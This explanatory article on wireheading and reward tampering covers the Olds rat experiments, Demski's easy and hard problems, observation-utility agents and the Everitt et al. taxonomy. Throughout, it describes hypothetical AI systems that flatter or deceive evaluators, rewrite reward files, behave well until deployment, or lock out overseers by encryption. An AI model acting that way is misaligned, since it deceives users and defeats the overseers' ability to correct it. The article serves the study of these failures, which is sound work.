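# Feedback tampering: the easy and hard problems of wireheading when a human supplies the reward

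## What is wireheading, and what does it have to do with human feedback?

Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the source of the reward instead of doing the task. The word goes back to rats that worked for electric current in their own brains. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect, which the two McGill University psychologists had found by accident. Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999) recounts that Olds meant to put electrodes into a part of the mid-brain that governs sleep. In one rat the electrode missed, and that rat kept going back to the corner of the box where he gave it current. He later kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform, with mash at the end of both arms and current halfway down the right one. The rat learned to run to the halfway point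 and stopped there, never going on to the food.

Olds then let rats switch on the current themselves by stepping on a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that without current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour after that. With current, they stepped on it 200 times an hour or more, and as many as 7,000 when the electrode was in the best spot. Olds recorded one rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably over a full day. His account is a little milder, at least about sleep, than retellings, which tend to add that the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

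The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in a 1969 story for people with such implants, and AI researchers later applied it to machines. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines it as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt it observes. The robot finds the place in its memory that holds the reward and writes the highest possible number there.

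When the reward comes from a person, the agent can tamper with more than its own memory. Suppose an assistant keeps a household's budget and answers questions about it. After each reply the user gives a rating from 0 to 10, and the company trains the assistant to produce replies that earn higher ratings. The user is the evaluator, the person whose judgments supply the reward. The assistant can earn a high rating by keeping the budget correctly. If it had access to the file that stores the ratings, it could also write tens into it. Or it could leave out the overdrawn account and praise the household's thrift, so that the user gives a high rating because they are pleased and misinformed. Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of AI agents, calls corrupting the scoring machinery the easy problem of wireheading, and influencing the evaluator the hard problem.

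### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which behaviour earns reward. In the standard model, the world is in some *state* at each time step, and the agent picks an *action*. For the budget assistant, the state includes the accounts, the conversation so far and the user's frame of mind, and the action is a reply. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

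Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. The usual formula, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) states it, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a rating of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

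The sum over time matters a great deal when a person does the rating. Suppose honest replies earn the assistant a 7 at each of three steps. Suppose it could instead spend the first step lowering the user's expectations, which earns a 5, and then earn a 9 at each of the next two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the honest replies total 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 = 18.97 and the alternative totals 5 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 20.39, so training favours lowering expectations. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate rating counts, so training favours honesty, 7 to 5. The sum doesn't depend on why the later ratings went up, so a rise counts the same whether the user's budget is in better order or the user's standards are lower.

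### Learning the reward from people

For some tasks, the designer can write the reward as a formula. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of this subject's vocabulary, uses a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area. Nobody can write such a formula for a helpful reply, but people can tell which of two replies is better, and a program can learn a reward function from many such judgments. This is called reward modelling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of reward modelling and the training that follows it.

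The reward model is typically a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$. Its training rests on a formula that links scores to human choices, given here as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the evaluator prefers the first reply. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts a 50% chance that the evaluator prefers the first reply. If the first score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the difference between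 scores, so the network learns how a reply ranks against others, not how good it is in absolute terms.

Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 by training Atari players and robotic agents from pairwise human preferences, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). For language models, the method has three stages. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions from examples, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score highly on the reward model. A penalty in the last stage keeps the language model close to where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and hard optimization against a proxy goes wrong.

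"The reward" can refer to three different things. The *intended reward function* is what the designers want rewarded, such as a correct budget that the user understands. The *implemented reward function* is what computes the reward, which in RLHF is the trained network. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that maximizing the reward received amounts to doing the task, an assumption that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues question. If the reward model is badly fitted, the implemented function differs from the intended one. Tampering with the stored output makes the observed reward differ from what the implemented function computed.

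*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) introduces notation for this second gap. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state $s$ and issues a reward $\check{r}$, which is 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where the function $d_s$ depends on the state of the world, including the agent's own sensor. Normally $d_s$ passes the judge's reward along unchanged, but if the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the judge decided.

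### Maximizing reward and maximizing utility

Should an agent of this kind rig the sensor? That depends on what it maximizes, and Everitt and Hutter set two definitions side by side. A reward agent picks the action with the highest expected observed reward:

$$V^{RL}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

Here $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs: how likely each state is after action $a$, and how likely each reward is in that state. A utility agent, a design they credit to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, has a utility function $u$ that assigns a value to states of the world directly:

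$$V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

The second formula no longer includes the reward signal. Suppose that honest play wins seven games in ten, while rigging the sensor to report a win loses the game. For the reward agent, honest play is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and rigging is worth a certain 1, so it rigs. For the utility agent, honest play is also worth 0.4, but rigging is worth −1 because the game is lost. The utility agent still predicts that the sensor would report a win, but it doesn't count that report when it calculates the value of rigging.

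Everitt and Hutter compare reward agents and utility agents to people who give opposite answers to Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine. The machine offers the most pleasant delusions imaginable but leaves its occupant useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter it, but a utility agent would not.

The utility agent looks like the obvious design, and the trouble with it is practical. Somebody has to specify $u$ by hand, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. The function also has to work on the agent's own internal picture of the world, which in a neural network its designers may be unable to read. Feedback from people became attractive precisely because it spares them this work: the evaluator only has to react to what the system does. It also brings the reward signal back in, along with whatever an agent can do to it. (Both definitions describe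 idealized maximizers. A network that has gone through reward training need not be either.)

### Tampering is different from gaming

Much of the bad behaviour that reward produces involves no tampering. In the best-known case, which Majha and colleagues retell, an AI meant to win a boat race learned to circle one spot and repeatedly collect a stray reward instead of heading for the finishing line. The boat didn't change how the game counted points. Its designers had written a reward function that rewarded the wrong thing, and the agent exploited it, which is called specification gaming. The budget assistant would be doing the same if its reward model favoured long answers, a known fault of RLHF that Lambert mentions, and it padded every reply as a result.

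Reward tampering, by contrast, is inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define "inappropriate" more exactly for the reward function. Designers hope that the implemented function will match the intended one, now or eventually, provided that certain conditions hold, such as nobody rewriting the code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers if its influence makes some of those conditions fail. An assistant that raises the user's rating by explaining something well has not tampered, because the designers meant feedback to work that way. But an assistant that lies to get the same rating has broken a condition they relied on, even if they never wrote it down. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function, influencing the feedback that trains it, and falsifying the information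 it receives.

Terms and categories vary between authors. "Reward hacking" usually covers any effective but unintended way of getting reward. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that uses the term in this broad sense, sorts cases by whether the reward signal is flawed or the learning environment is too loosely constrained, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game shows why. It lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so an agent could in principle use it to set its own score. That would be tampering with the reward through a flaw in the environment.

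The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better data and a better-fitted reward model help against gaming. They help much less against an agent that can interfere with the data or the people who supply it, since even a perfect reward function offers no protection once someone replaces it.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Causal influence diagrams lay out what affects what, which helps us work out whether a given design gives an agent a reason to tamper. Each is a graph with three kinds of node and no loops. Square *decision nodes* stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped *utility nodes* for the reward it maximizes, and round *chance nodes* for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when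 it chooses. Probabilities attached to each node specify how strongly it depends on the nodes that point to it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that once the agent has a policy, the diagram yields a joint probability distribution over everything in it.

Four nodes are enough to represent a single exchange with the budget assistant. The reply is the decision, the rating is the reward, and the two chance nodes are the user's mood before reading and standards after reading.

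- reply → rating
- reply → user's standards → rating
- user's earlier mood → rating

An instrumental goal is something the agent benefits from causing because it leads to more reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues require that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the observed reward. In a diagram, arrows must represent both of these effects, so **the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence X only if X lies on a directed path from its decision to its reward**. A directed path is one that follows the arrows forwards.

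The user's earlier mood fails this test. It affects the rating, and an assistant that could see it might well adapt its reply to it, but no arrow leads from the reply to the mood, so the assistant can't raise its rating by changing the mood. The user's standards pass because they sit between the reply and the rating, which means the assistant could gain by lowering them. The reply has to affect the rating, or there would be nothing to learn from, but the test doesn't separate the influence that the designers want from the influence that they fear. The designers have to do that themselves, by giving separate nodes to the things they want the agent to affect and the things they want it to leave alone.

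*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule for diagrams with one decision and applies it to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its reward. For instance, a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by showing posts that stir strong feelings. The paper's remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the reward, and so the incentive to change them, while the system still has reason to pick posts that the user would like. The remedy works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data already contain the effect of earlier posts on the user's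 opinions, the changed opinions affect the reward again through the data.

If no path exists and the diagram accurately shows the causes at work, the agent cannot gain by influencing X, however capable it becomes. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one. For example, the user's standards may be so firm that no reply ever moves them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that when a path exists, at least one set of probabilities compatible with the diagram would create the incentive. The graph doesn't show whether the real probabilities do, how strong the incentive is, or whether a given system is capable enough to notice and use the opportunity.

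## Why is corrupting the machinery the easy problem and influencing the person the hard one?

Demski drew the distinction in 2017, in a write-up of a conversation with fellow researcher Scott Garrabrant. He calls corrupting the machinery the easy problem because, if the designers already have a function that scores outcomes correctly, one change in how the agent uses it removes the agent's reason to corrupt it. He isn't claiming that engineers can readily secure the file where a real system stores its ratings. When the standard of success is a person's judgment, it isn't clear that any design change would remove the agent's reason to corrupt that judgment.

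### Judging a plan with the present box

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a reward button. The agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment it might be in. Its programmers press the button when it does something they like, hoping it will use its intelligence to work out what they want. But AIXI will use its intelligence to take control of the button instead, because that earns more reward. It might also behave well throughout training and take control only after deployment.

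Suppose the programmers then build the button into the agent, as a sealed box that observes what is happening and issues reward. The box could itself be an intelligent program that punishes attempts to modify it. The agent still chooses actions by predicting what the box will output, and a rewritten box outputs more reward than an intact one. So an agent that understands its situation still has a motive to get past the punishments.

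The remedy is for the agent to score each plan with the current box instead of predicting what the box will output. When it considers a plan to rewrite the box, it scores the resulting future with today's box. If today's box gives points for a correct household budget, and nobody in that future has worked on the budget, the plan scores badly. Like the utility agent in the chess example, the agent ignores what the tampered box would output. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called such an agent an observation-utility maximizer. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, traces the idea back through Dewey to Nick Hay in 2005.

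In Demski's account, the observation-utility design doesn't need the patches that a reward maximizer does. The designers of a reward maximizer can punish it for manipulating the signal, or distort its beliefs so that it thinks manipulation is impossible. But as long as the agent keeps learning, it can find a method that nobody thought to punish.

### Using a goal and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name to talk about the word. Demski finds a similar difference between the two agents. The reward maximizer pursues whatever fits the description "the function in the utility module" at the time, while the observation-utility agent pursues the function itself.

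For example, suppose a shopping list reads bread, milk and eggs, and the shop has run out of eggs. A shopper who only wants the trolley to match the list can succeed by crossing out the eggs, but one who has read the list and now wants bread, milk and eggs gains nothing by crossing anything out.

You can see the difference in what the budget assistant would choose. Suppose it can do honest work on the accounts, flatter the user and leave out the overdrawn account, or skip the work and write a 10 into the ratings file. The table gives three scores for each option.

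| Option | Number that ends up in the file | Quality of the budget, by a formula the designers wrote | Rating the user would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flattery | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Editing the file | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A reward maximizer chooses by the first column and edits the file. If the company locks the file, the maximizer flatters the user instead. An observation-utility agent whose goal is the designers' formula chooses by the second column and does honest work. It could edit the file, but the formula gives that no value.

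If an observation-utility agent's goal is instead the rating that the user will report, it judges plans by the third column. It has no reason to forge a 10 in the file, because that doesn't change what the user would report, so the easy problem is solved. But it picks flattery, 9 to 7. The observation-utility design is still working as intended, since the agent judges plans with its present function and would resist any change to it. However, the function itself contains a mention, "whatever the user reports", so the agent can now gain by altering the user.

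The second agent behaves well only because its designers had a formula for a good budget, but they have no such formula for most of what people want from an assistant.

### When the goal is in someone's head

If flattery works by deceiving the user, a designer might make the goal what the user wants instead of what the user says. Demski and Garrabrant describe a drug that changes people's preferences so that they care only about taking the drug. An observation-utility agent that aims to satisfy people could have a motive to hand it out, since that makes its job easier. The budget assistant could similarly praise the user for months, until the user no longer cares about the accounts and honestly prefers to hear how well things are going. The user would then no longer be deceived, and their wishes would be easier to satisfy than before.

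The agent also has to identify the person in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant note that object recognition that is only decent on average could lead back to wireheading. An agent that tries to satisfy whatever its recognizer classifies as a human could gain by producing something else that the recognizer misclassifies as a satisfied human.

The closest equivalent of the observation-utility approach, with the user in place of the box, would be to show each plan to the user as they are now, before any flattery or drug. The present user would presumably reject a plan to manipulate them. This is the idea behind approval-directed agents, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed. But the agent can't consult the user as often as it can run a program like the box. Byrnes points out that even one person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year.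 An AI would also frame its plans in terms of an internal model that people may be unable to understand. So the agent needs a learned predictor of what the user would approve, which can be wrong and which makes the agent depend heavily on how much the user knows.

The other option is to let the agent go on learning what the user wants while it works. Dewey proposed agents of this kind and called them value learners. A value learner has several candidate utility functions and a rule for how evidence changes their probabilities. In symbols, it values an action as

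$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, $U$ is a candidate utility function, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one in light of that history.

The post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent has to judge outcomes by the probabilities it will hold later. If it used its present ones, it would have no reason to learn anything about its goal. Suppose a drone must deliver a sandwich to you, and you are equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivering to the right place is worth 10, and finding out where you are first lowers the total by 1. If the drone judged every outcome by its present probabilities, going to either place would be worth 5 and finding out first would be worth 4, so it wouldn't find out. If it judges each outcome by what it will know by then, finding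 out first is worth 9.

That flexibility is safe if the evidence is your location, which the drone can't change by looking, but when the evidence is what a person says, safety depends on the rule $P(U \mid h)$. Suppose the rule takes the user's statements at face value. If the assistant works honestly, the user says that accuracy matters, and the assistant can score 7 by that standard. If it spends months on praise, the user says that only praise matters, and it can score 9, so the formula favours praise. Dewey's summary of the method requires designers to supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function. For human wishes, most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition, because the rule would have to separate statements that reveal what someone wants from statements the agent has caused them to make. *Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick check for any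 such design: if the AI had a magic button that rewrote human brains, would it expect to gain by pressing it?

Demski and Garrabrant summarize the pattern as "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They leave open whether it is a known form of Goodhart's law, a new form, or something else. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it. This could happen because most ordinary actions involve no manipulation, but the few that score extremely well on a given measure may be mostly manipulation. The agent may also break the link between measure and goal by intervening on the measure, as when praise raises ratings that used to follow good work.

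The goal is a "stable pointer to value". In programming, a pointer is a stored address where the computer can find something. A stable pointer would direct an agent to what people value without stating those values in full or giving the agent a reason to tamper with them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth borrows the name from Demski and agrees that the difficulty lies in the "pointers" part, not the "values" part.

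*Embedded Agency* treats all this as part of *robust delegation*, one of four areas into which it divides the theory of agents that belong to the world they act on. In robust delegation, an agent creates a successor to pursue its goals. It decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine being the successor, as if trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be confused about the world, and you may notice that the right questions can make it seem to want almost anything. Even if you mean well, you have to choose the questions, and your choice partly determines the answer. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we don't yet know what it would mean for a successor not to work against us.

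### Why examples can't rule out the wrong goal

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, argues that designers can't teach a system the right goal by example, even if they include examples of cheating. In his test case, people teach a system to build bridges by showing it cases of successful bridge-building and cases of other things, and it learns to tell them apart.

In the simplest version, the system learns to classify its own camera images. It can then get a positive classification by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Judging plans with the current classifier doesn't help, because it would also accept the video. The teachers can add negative examples, such as a television in front of the lens, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning and the classifier doesn't.

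A better version has two parts. One is trained only to predict well, and learns a model of the physical world. The other learns which states of that model count as bridge-building. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already argued for computing utility from a learned model of the environment in this way. This version rejects the video because its model contains a screen and no bridge, so it should also reject new tricks, even those nobody has trained it against.

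The labels are still a problem. Suppose people label 1,000 recorded situations and get ten wrong, perhaps because some half-built bridges looked finished from the camera's angle. The intended concept of bridge-building matches 990 of the labels. A rival hypothesis, that bridge-building means any situation people recorded as an example for this system and labelled as bridge-building, matches all 1,000. With perfect labelling the two would tie, so the rival always fits at least as well as the intended concept.

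To rule out the rival, the teachers would need a case they had labelled both as bridge-building and as something else, which is impossible. If they suspect cheating and mark a situation as negative, it is negative under the rival too. A system with this goal gains whenever people label a recorded situation as bridge-building, whatever leads them to do so, and one way to gain is to influence the people who do the labelling.

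The argument shows that the examples can't rule out the rival concept, but a learning system might still settle on the intended one. The rival involves people, records and labels, so a system that strongly favours simple explanations could pass it over if its model of the world makes "bridge" a simple idea. Demski has since allowed that strong prior assumptions could lead a system to the intended concept, though the rival will usually predict the feedback slightly better. Other researchers object that reward-trained agents needn't aim at their reward.

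Demski's remedy is to change the kind of feedback that people give. Instead of labelling only recorded situations, they would judge the system's hypotheses about what bridge-building is, and the system would try to anticipate those judgments when choosing between them. He isn't sure how this should work in detail. One version asks people to classify made-up cases, including cases in imaginary worlds where nobody is evaluating bridges. For example, they might be asked about a finished bridge across a river in a world without people. The intended concept counts this as a bridge, but the rival hypothesis doesn't, since nobody there has recorded or labelled anything. People will say that it is a bridge, which is evidence against the rival hypothesis.

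A cleverer rival hypothesis, "whatever the evaluators answer when someone describes a case to them", could survive because it fits the imaginary cases as well as the real ones. Demski himself points out that, in general, feedback on a system's outputs alone can't distinguish a system that has grasped the concept from one that has modelled the people giving the feedback. To catch the cleverer rival, evaluators would have to examine the hypothesis directly, which requires someone to explain the system's learned model in terms that people understand. *Stable Pointers to Value II* identifies this as the unsolved part of the proposal.

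### An agent inside its own utility function

Even an agent that knows its utility function can face the hard problem if it can't work out the function's value, perhaps because the calculation is too long to finish. This kind of uncertainty is called *logical* uncertainty. Most people are logically uncertain about the trillionth digit of π, which they could in principle calculate but haven't.

Demski gives the example of an AI that aims at whatever an imaginary version of human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI can't simulate such a society, so it reasons about what the society would decide. Suppose the society realizes that it is a thought experiment with a bearing on the real world. To understand what it is deciding about, it simulates the real world, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that the copy can break out of the simulation and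 dictate the society's decisions.

The copy runs the same program on the same information, so it does what the AI does. If the AI is disposed to take over in such a position, the copy dictates the society's verdict, and the AI does best if that verdict is easy to satisfy. Suppose an undisturbed society would set standards by which the AI's best plan earns 60 out of 100. Under the copy's control, the society could decide that doing nothing earns 100. The AI gains even though it never edits its own code and judges every plan with its present function, because the function's result depends on what the AI is disposed to do.

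One could try to ensure that the imaginary society never learns what it is or never builds copies of the AI. Demski objects that a design shouldn't rely on assumptions about what people will do if it can avoid them. He thinks the AI should instead ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. The society could then contain any number of copies without affecting the verdict.

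This resembles two existing ideas. The first is indifference, which means building an agent so that it has nothing to gain from changing its own values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example of an indifferent agent that learns its values without any motive to manipulate the learning. The second is causal decision theory, under which an agent should weigh only what its action would cause. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent weighs everything it would expect on learning that it had taken the action. If two robots have the same code and the same experiences, an evidential reasoner in one of them would choose as though it were steering both, and a causal reasoner would not. The AI's real action is correlated with the imaginary society's verdict but doesn't cause it, so a causal reasoner ignores the verdict.

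Demski traces both problems to the question of what should change when an agent's beliefs or goals don't match the world. Following the philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, he says causal decision theory gets this right, because it changes beliefs to match the world and changes the world to match goals. The shopper who crosses out the eggs has changed the goal to match the world. On this account, the easy problem is to change the right thing when the agent has its utility function, and the hard problem is to do so when it can't observe its utility directly. Demski adds that an agent with a stable pointer to a person would also be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it.

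He warns that this picture is a little too clean and probably badly wrong in some respect, since several of these concepts are likely to split into distinct ones on closer examination. Indifference looks like one of them. An AI that reasons about an imaginary society has no good reason to influence the society's verdict, so it can safely ignore all such influence. But the budget assistant has to ask its user questions and explain the accounts, and both change what the user will say they want. It can't ignore all of these effects and still learn anything from the user.

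## Which parts of the reward process can an agent tamper with?

A reward function computes an agent's reward from a record of what happened, and in many systems people's judgments determine that function. An agent may be able to interfere with the record, the function, or the judgments, and Everitt and colleagues classify reward tampering by where the interference happens.

Suppose the company behind the budget assistant uses its users' ratings to train a program that scores each reply by comparing it with the household's bank statements. If the assistant rewrites the program so that every reply scores 10, that is *reward function tampering*. If it flatters users until their ratings teach the program to reward flattery, that is *feedback tampering*. If it gives the program a forged bank statement, that is *RF-input tampering*, where RF stands for reward function.

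The first version of the paper, from 2019, includes made-up examples of each kind. An automated system administrator notices that one value in the computer's memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the value far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it. A city's AI uses a web form to learn what residents want, discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon approves all its own actions, including the approvals themselves. A factory robot sticks coloured tape around the building so that its image-based reward function registers the boxes as already moved.

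In a causal influence diagram, each kind of tampering is a path from the agent's action to its reward through something the designers wanted the agent to leave alone. Every remedy in the paper works by removing such a path.

| Kind of tampering | What the agent interferes with | Path in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | The function that computes the reward | action → reward function → reward |
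| Feedback tampering | The judgments that train the function | action → feedback → reward function → reward |
| RF-input tampering | The information the function receives | action → sensors or files → function's input → reward |

In the 2021 journal version, Everitt and Hutter, joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, classify tampering differently. They group feedback tampering with "wireheading", which here means changing the reward function directly, and call both RF tampering because in both cases the agent ends up with a different reward function from the one it should have had. They treat RF-input tampering separately because the function stays intact and only its input is false.

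In an online discussion of the paper, Everitt also matched the 2019 categories to Demski's terms. He equates the easy problem of wireheading with reward function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering, and he doesn't think RF-input tampering fits either. The match is close but not exact. The city's AI tampers with feedback by filling in forms, which is more like editing a file than flattering a resident. Demski illustrates the hard problem with an AI that dictates the verdict of an imaginary society, but that AI receives no feedback.

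### Rocks and diamonds

The grid game with rocks and diamonds shows what a standard reinforcement learner does when it can reach its own reward function. The grid holds one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The designers still want only diamonds in the goal area, but the reward now depends on two adjustable numbers, the reward parameters:

$$R_t = \Theta_t^{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_t^{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

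Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on a tile, that tile's parameter flips. The tiles represent the fact that a real reward program runs on a computer, which a capable agent might be able to reach.

The same idea in general form gives the observed and intended rewards:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world apart from the reward function, including the positions of the agent and the objects. $\Theta_t$ is the reward function the computer implements at time $t$, and $\Theta_*$ is the one the designers intend. In the grid, $\Theta_*$ gives +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

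In the 2019 version, the parameters start correct, and the agent gains by flipping the rock parameter. The 2021 version starts with a wrong setting and adds a tile for the user, who can correct the parameters. For example, suppose a programmer accidentally swapped the signs, so the game starts by rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. Suppose also that the goal area has room for all four objects. The table gives the reward per time step once the agent has arranged the objects in the best way for each setting.

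| Reward parameters | What the agent collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped by mistake: diamond −1, rock +1 | Three rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Corrected by the user: diamond +1, rock −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Both +1 | Everything | 4 | −2 |

A standard agent maximizes the total future observed reward it expects, whichever parameters produce it. So it sets both parameters to +1, avoids the user, and pushes everything into the goal area. Agents that score their plans with the current parameters, or that treat feedback as evidence about $\Theta_*$, behave differently in the same grid.

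The 2019 version also has a game for feedback tampering, with an expert and a fool in place of the parameter tiles. The intended values for diamonds and rocks are each +1 or −1 at random, and the agent isn't told which. The expert reports the true values, while the fool reports +1 for both regardless of the true values. A naive reward model treats any report it receives as accurate.

With one diamond and three rocks, an agent that asks the expert gets an average of 2 in both observed and intended reward, because each of the four objects has an even chance of being worth collecting. An agent that asks the fool collects all four objects and observes a reward of 4, but the intended reward averages 0, because each object is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The standard agent therefore asks the fool. It only chooses whose answer will determine the reward, without rewriting any code or deceiving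 anyone, and the fool's answer is sincere.

### Which changes to the reward function are legitimate?

An agent can change its reward function by visiting the user tile or by stepping on the parameter tiles. The designers want it to do only the first, so they can't define tampering as any change the agent makes to its reward function.

They also can't define tampering by whether it makes the reward function worse. In the swapped game, the agent could step once on each parameter tile, which would flip both signs and make the implemented reward function exactly match the intended one. Even the standard agent's tampering improves the outcome slightly, since collecting everything has an intended reward of −2 and obeying the programmer's mistake has an intended reward of −3.

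Everitt and colleagues instead define tampering by how the change comes about, specifically whether the agent broke a condition that the designers relied on. The paper calls these the *intended-RF conditions*. In the grid, one such condition might be that only the user changes the parameters. An agent that goes to the user respects this condition, but one that steps on the parameter tiles breaks it, even if it happens to land on the correct setting. Designers still have good reason to object in that case, because an agent that can rewrite its reward function could also rewrite it incorrectly.

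The definition concerns the agent's influence, whether or not the agent has an instrumental goal to exert it. An agent that crosses a parameter tile because the tile is on the shortest route to a diamond has broken the condition without gaining from the change. The 2019 version distinguishes such accidents from tampering, and both from correction by the user, according to what initiated the change.

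None of this is visible in the standard description of a decision problem. We can treat the positions of the objects and the reward parameters as one combined state, $(S_t, \Theta_t)$. The reward is then a fixed function of the combined state, and this function never changes. In that description, the standard agent hasn't tampered with anything. It has found the states with the highest reward and gone there, which is what reinforcement learning asks of it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards introduced earlier, can't settle whether an agent is tampering. Somebody has to mark part of the state as the reward function and state how it ought to change. (Researchers have also proposed decision problems that represent corrupt feedback explicitly, so that the feedback an agent receives can differ from the feedback that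 someone gave.)

This lets the definition work for any task and any idea of what the task requires. But it doesn't help designers choose the conditions, and they may not realize they were relying on one until an agent breaks it.

### Falsifying what the reward function receives

In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only the agent's own tile and the eight around it. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the picture, which moves with the agent like a photograph taped to the lens. The best strategy is to learn the way to the goal area, cover the whole view with fake diamonds, and then walk there from memory. The reward function then counts the fake diamonds as real ones in the goal area.

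In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study a more general form of this problem. They imagine a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can give the box a program that transforms what the world would have shown into what the agent observes. They then work out which of four idealized agents would use the box.

For a reinforcement learner, the reward is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box works. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward that it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would otherwise get the full reward in a world without a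 box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

An agent whose goal refers to its observations also uses the box, because it can show itself that it has succeeded. The observation-utility design can't prevent this, just as it couldn't stop the bridge-building classifier from accepting a video. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns most from what it can't predict, and its own program for the box can't give it new information about the outside world.

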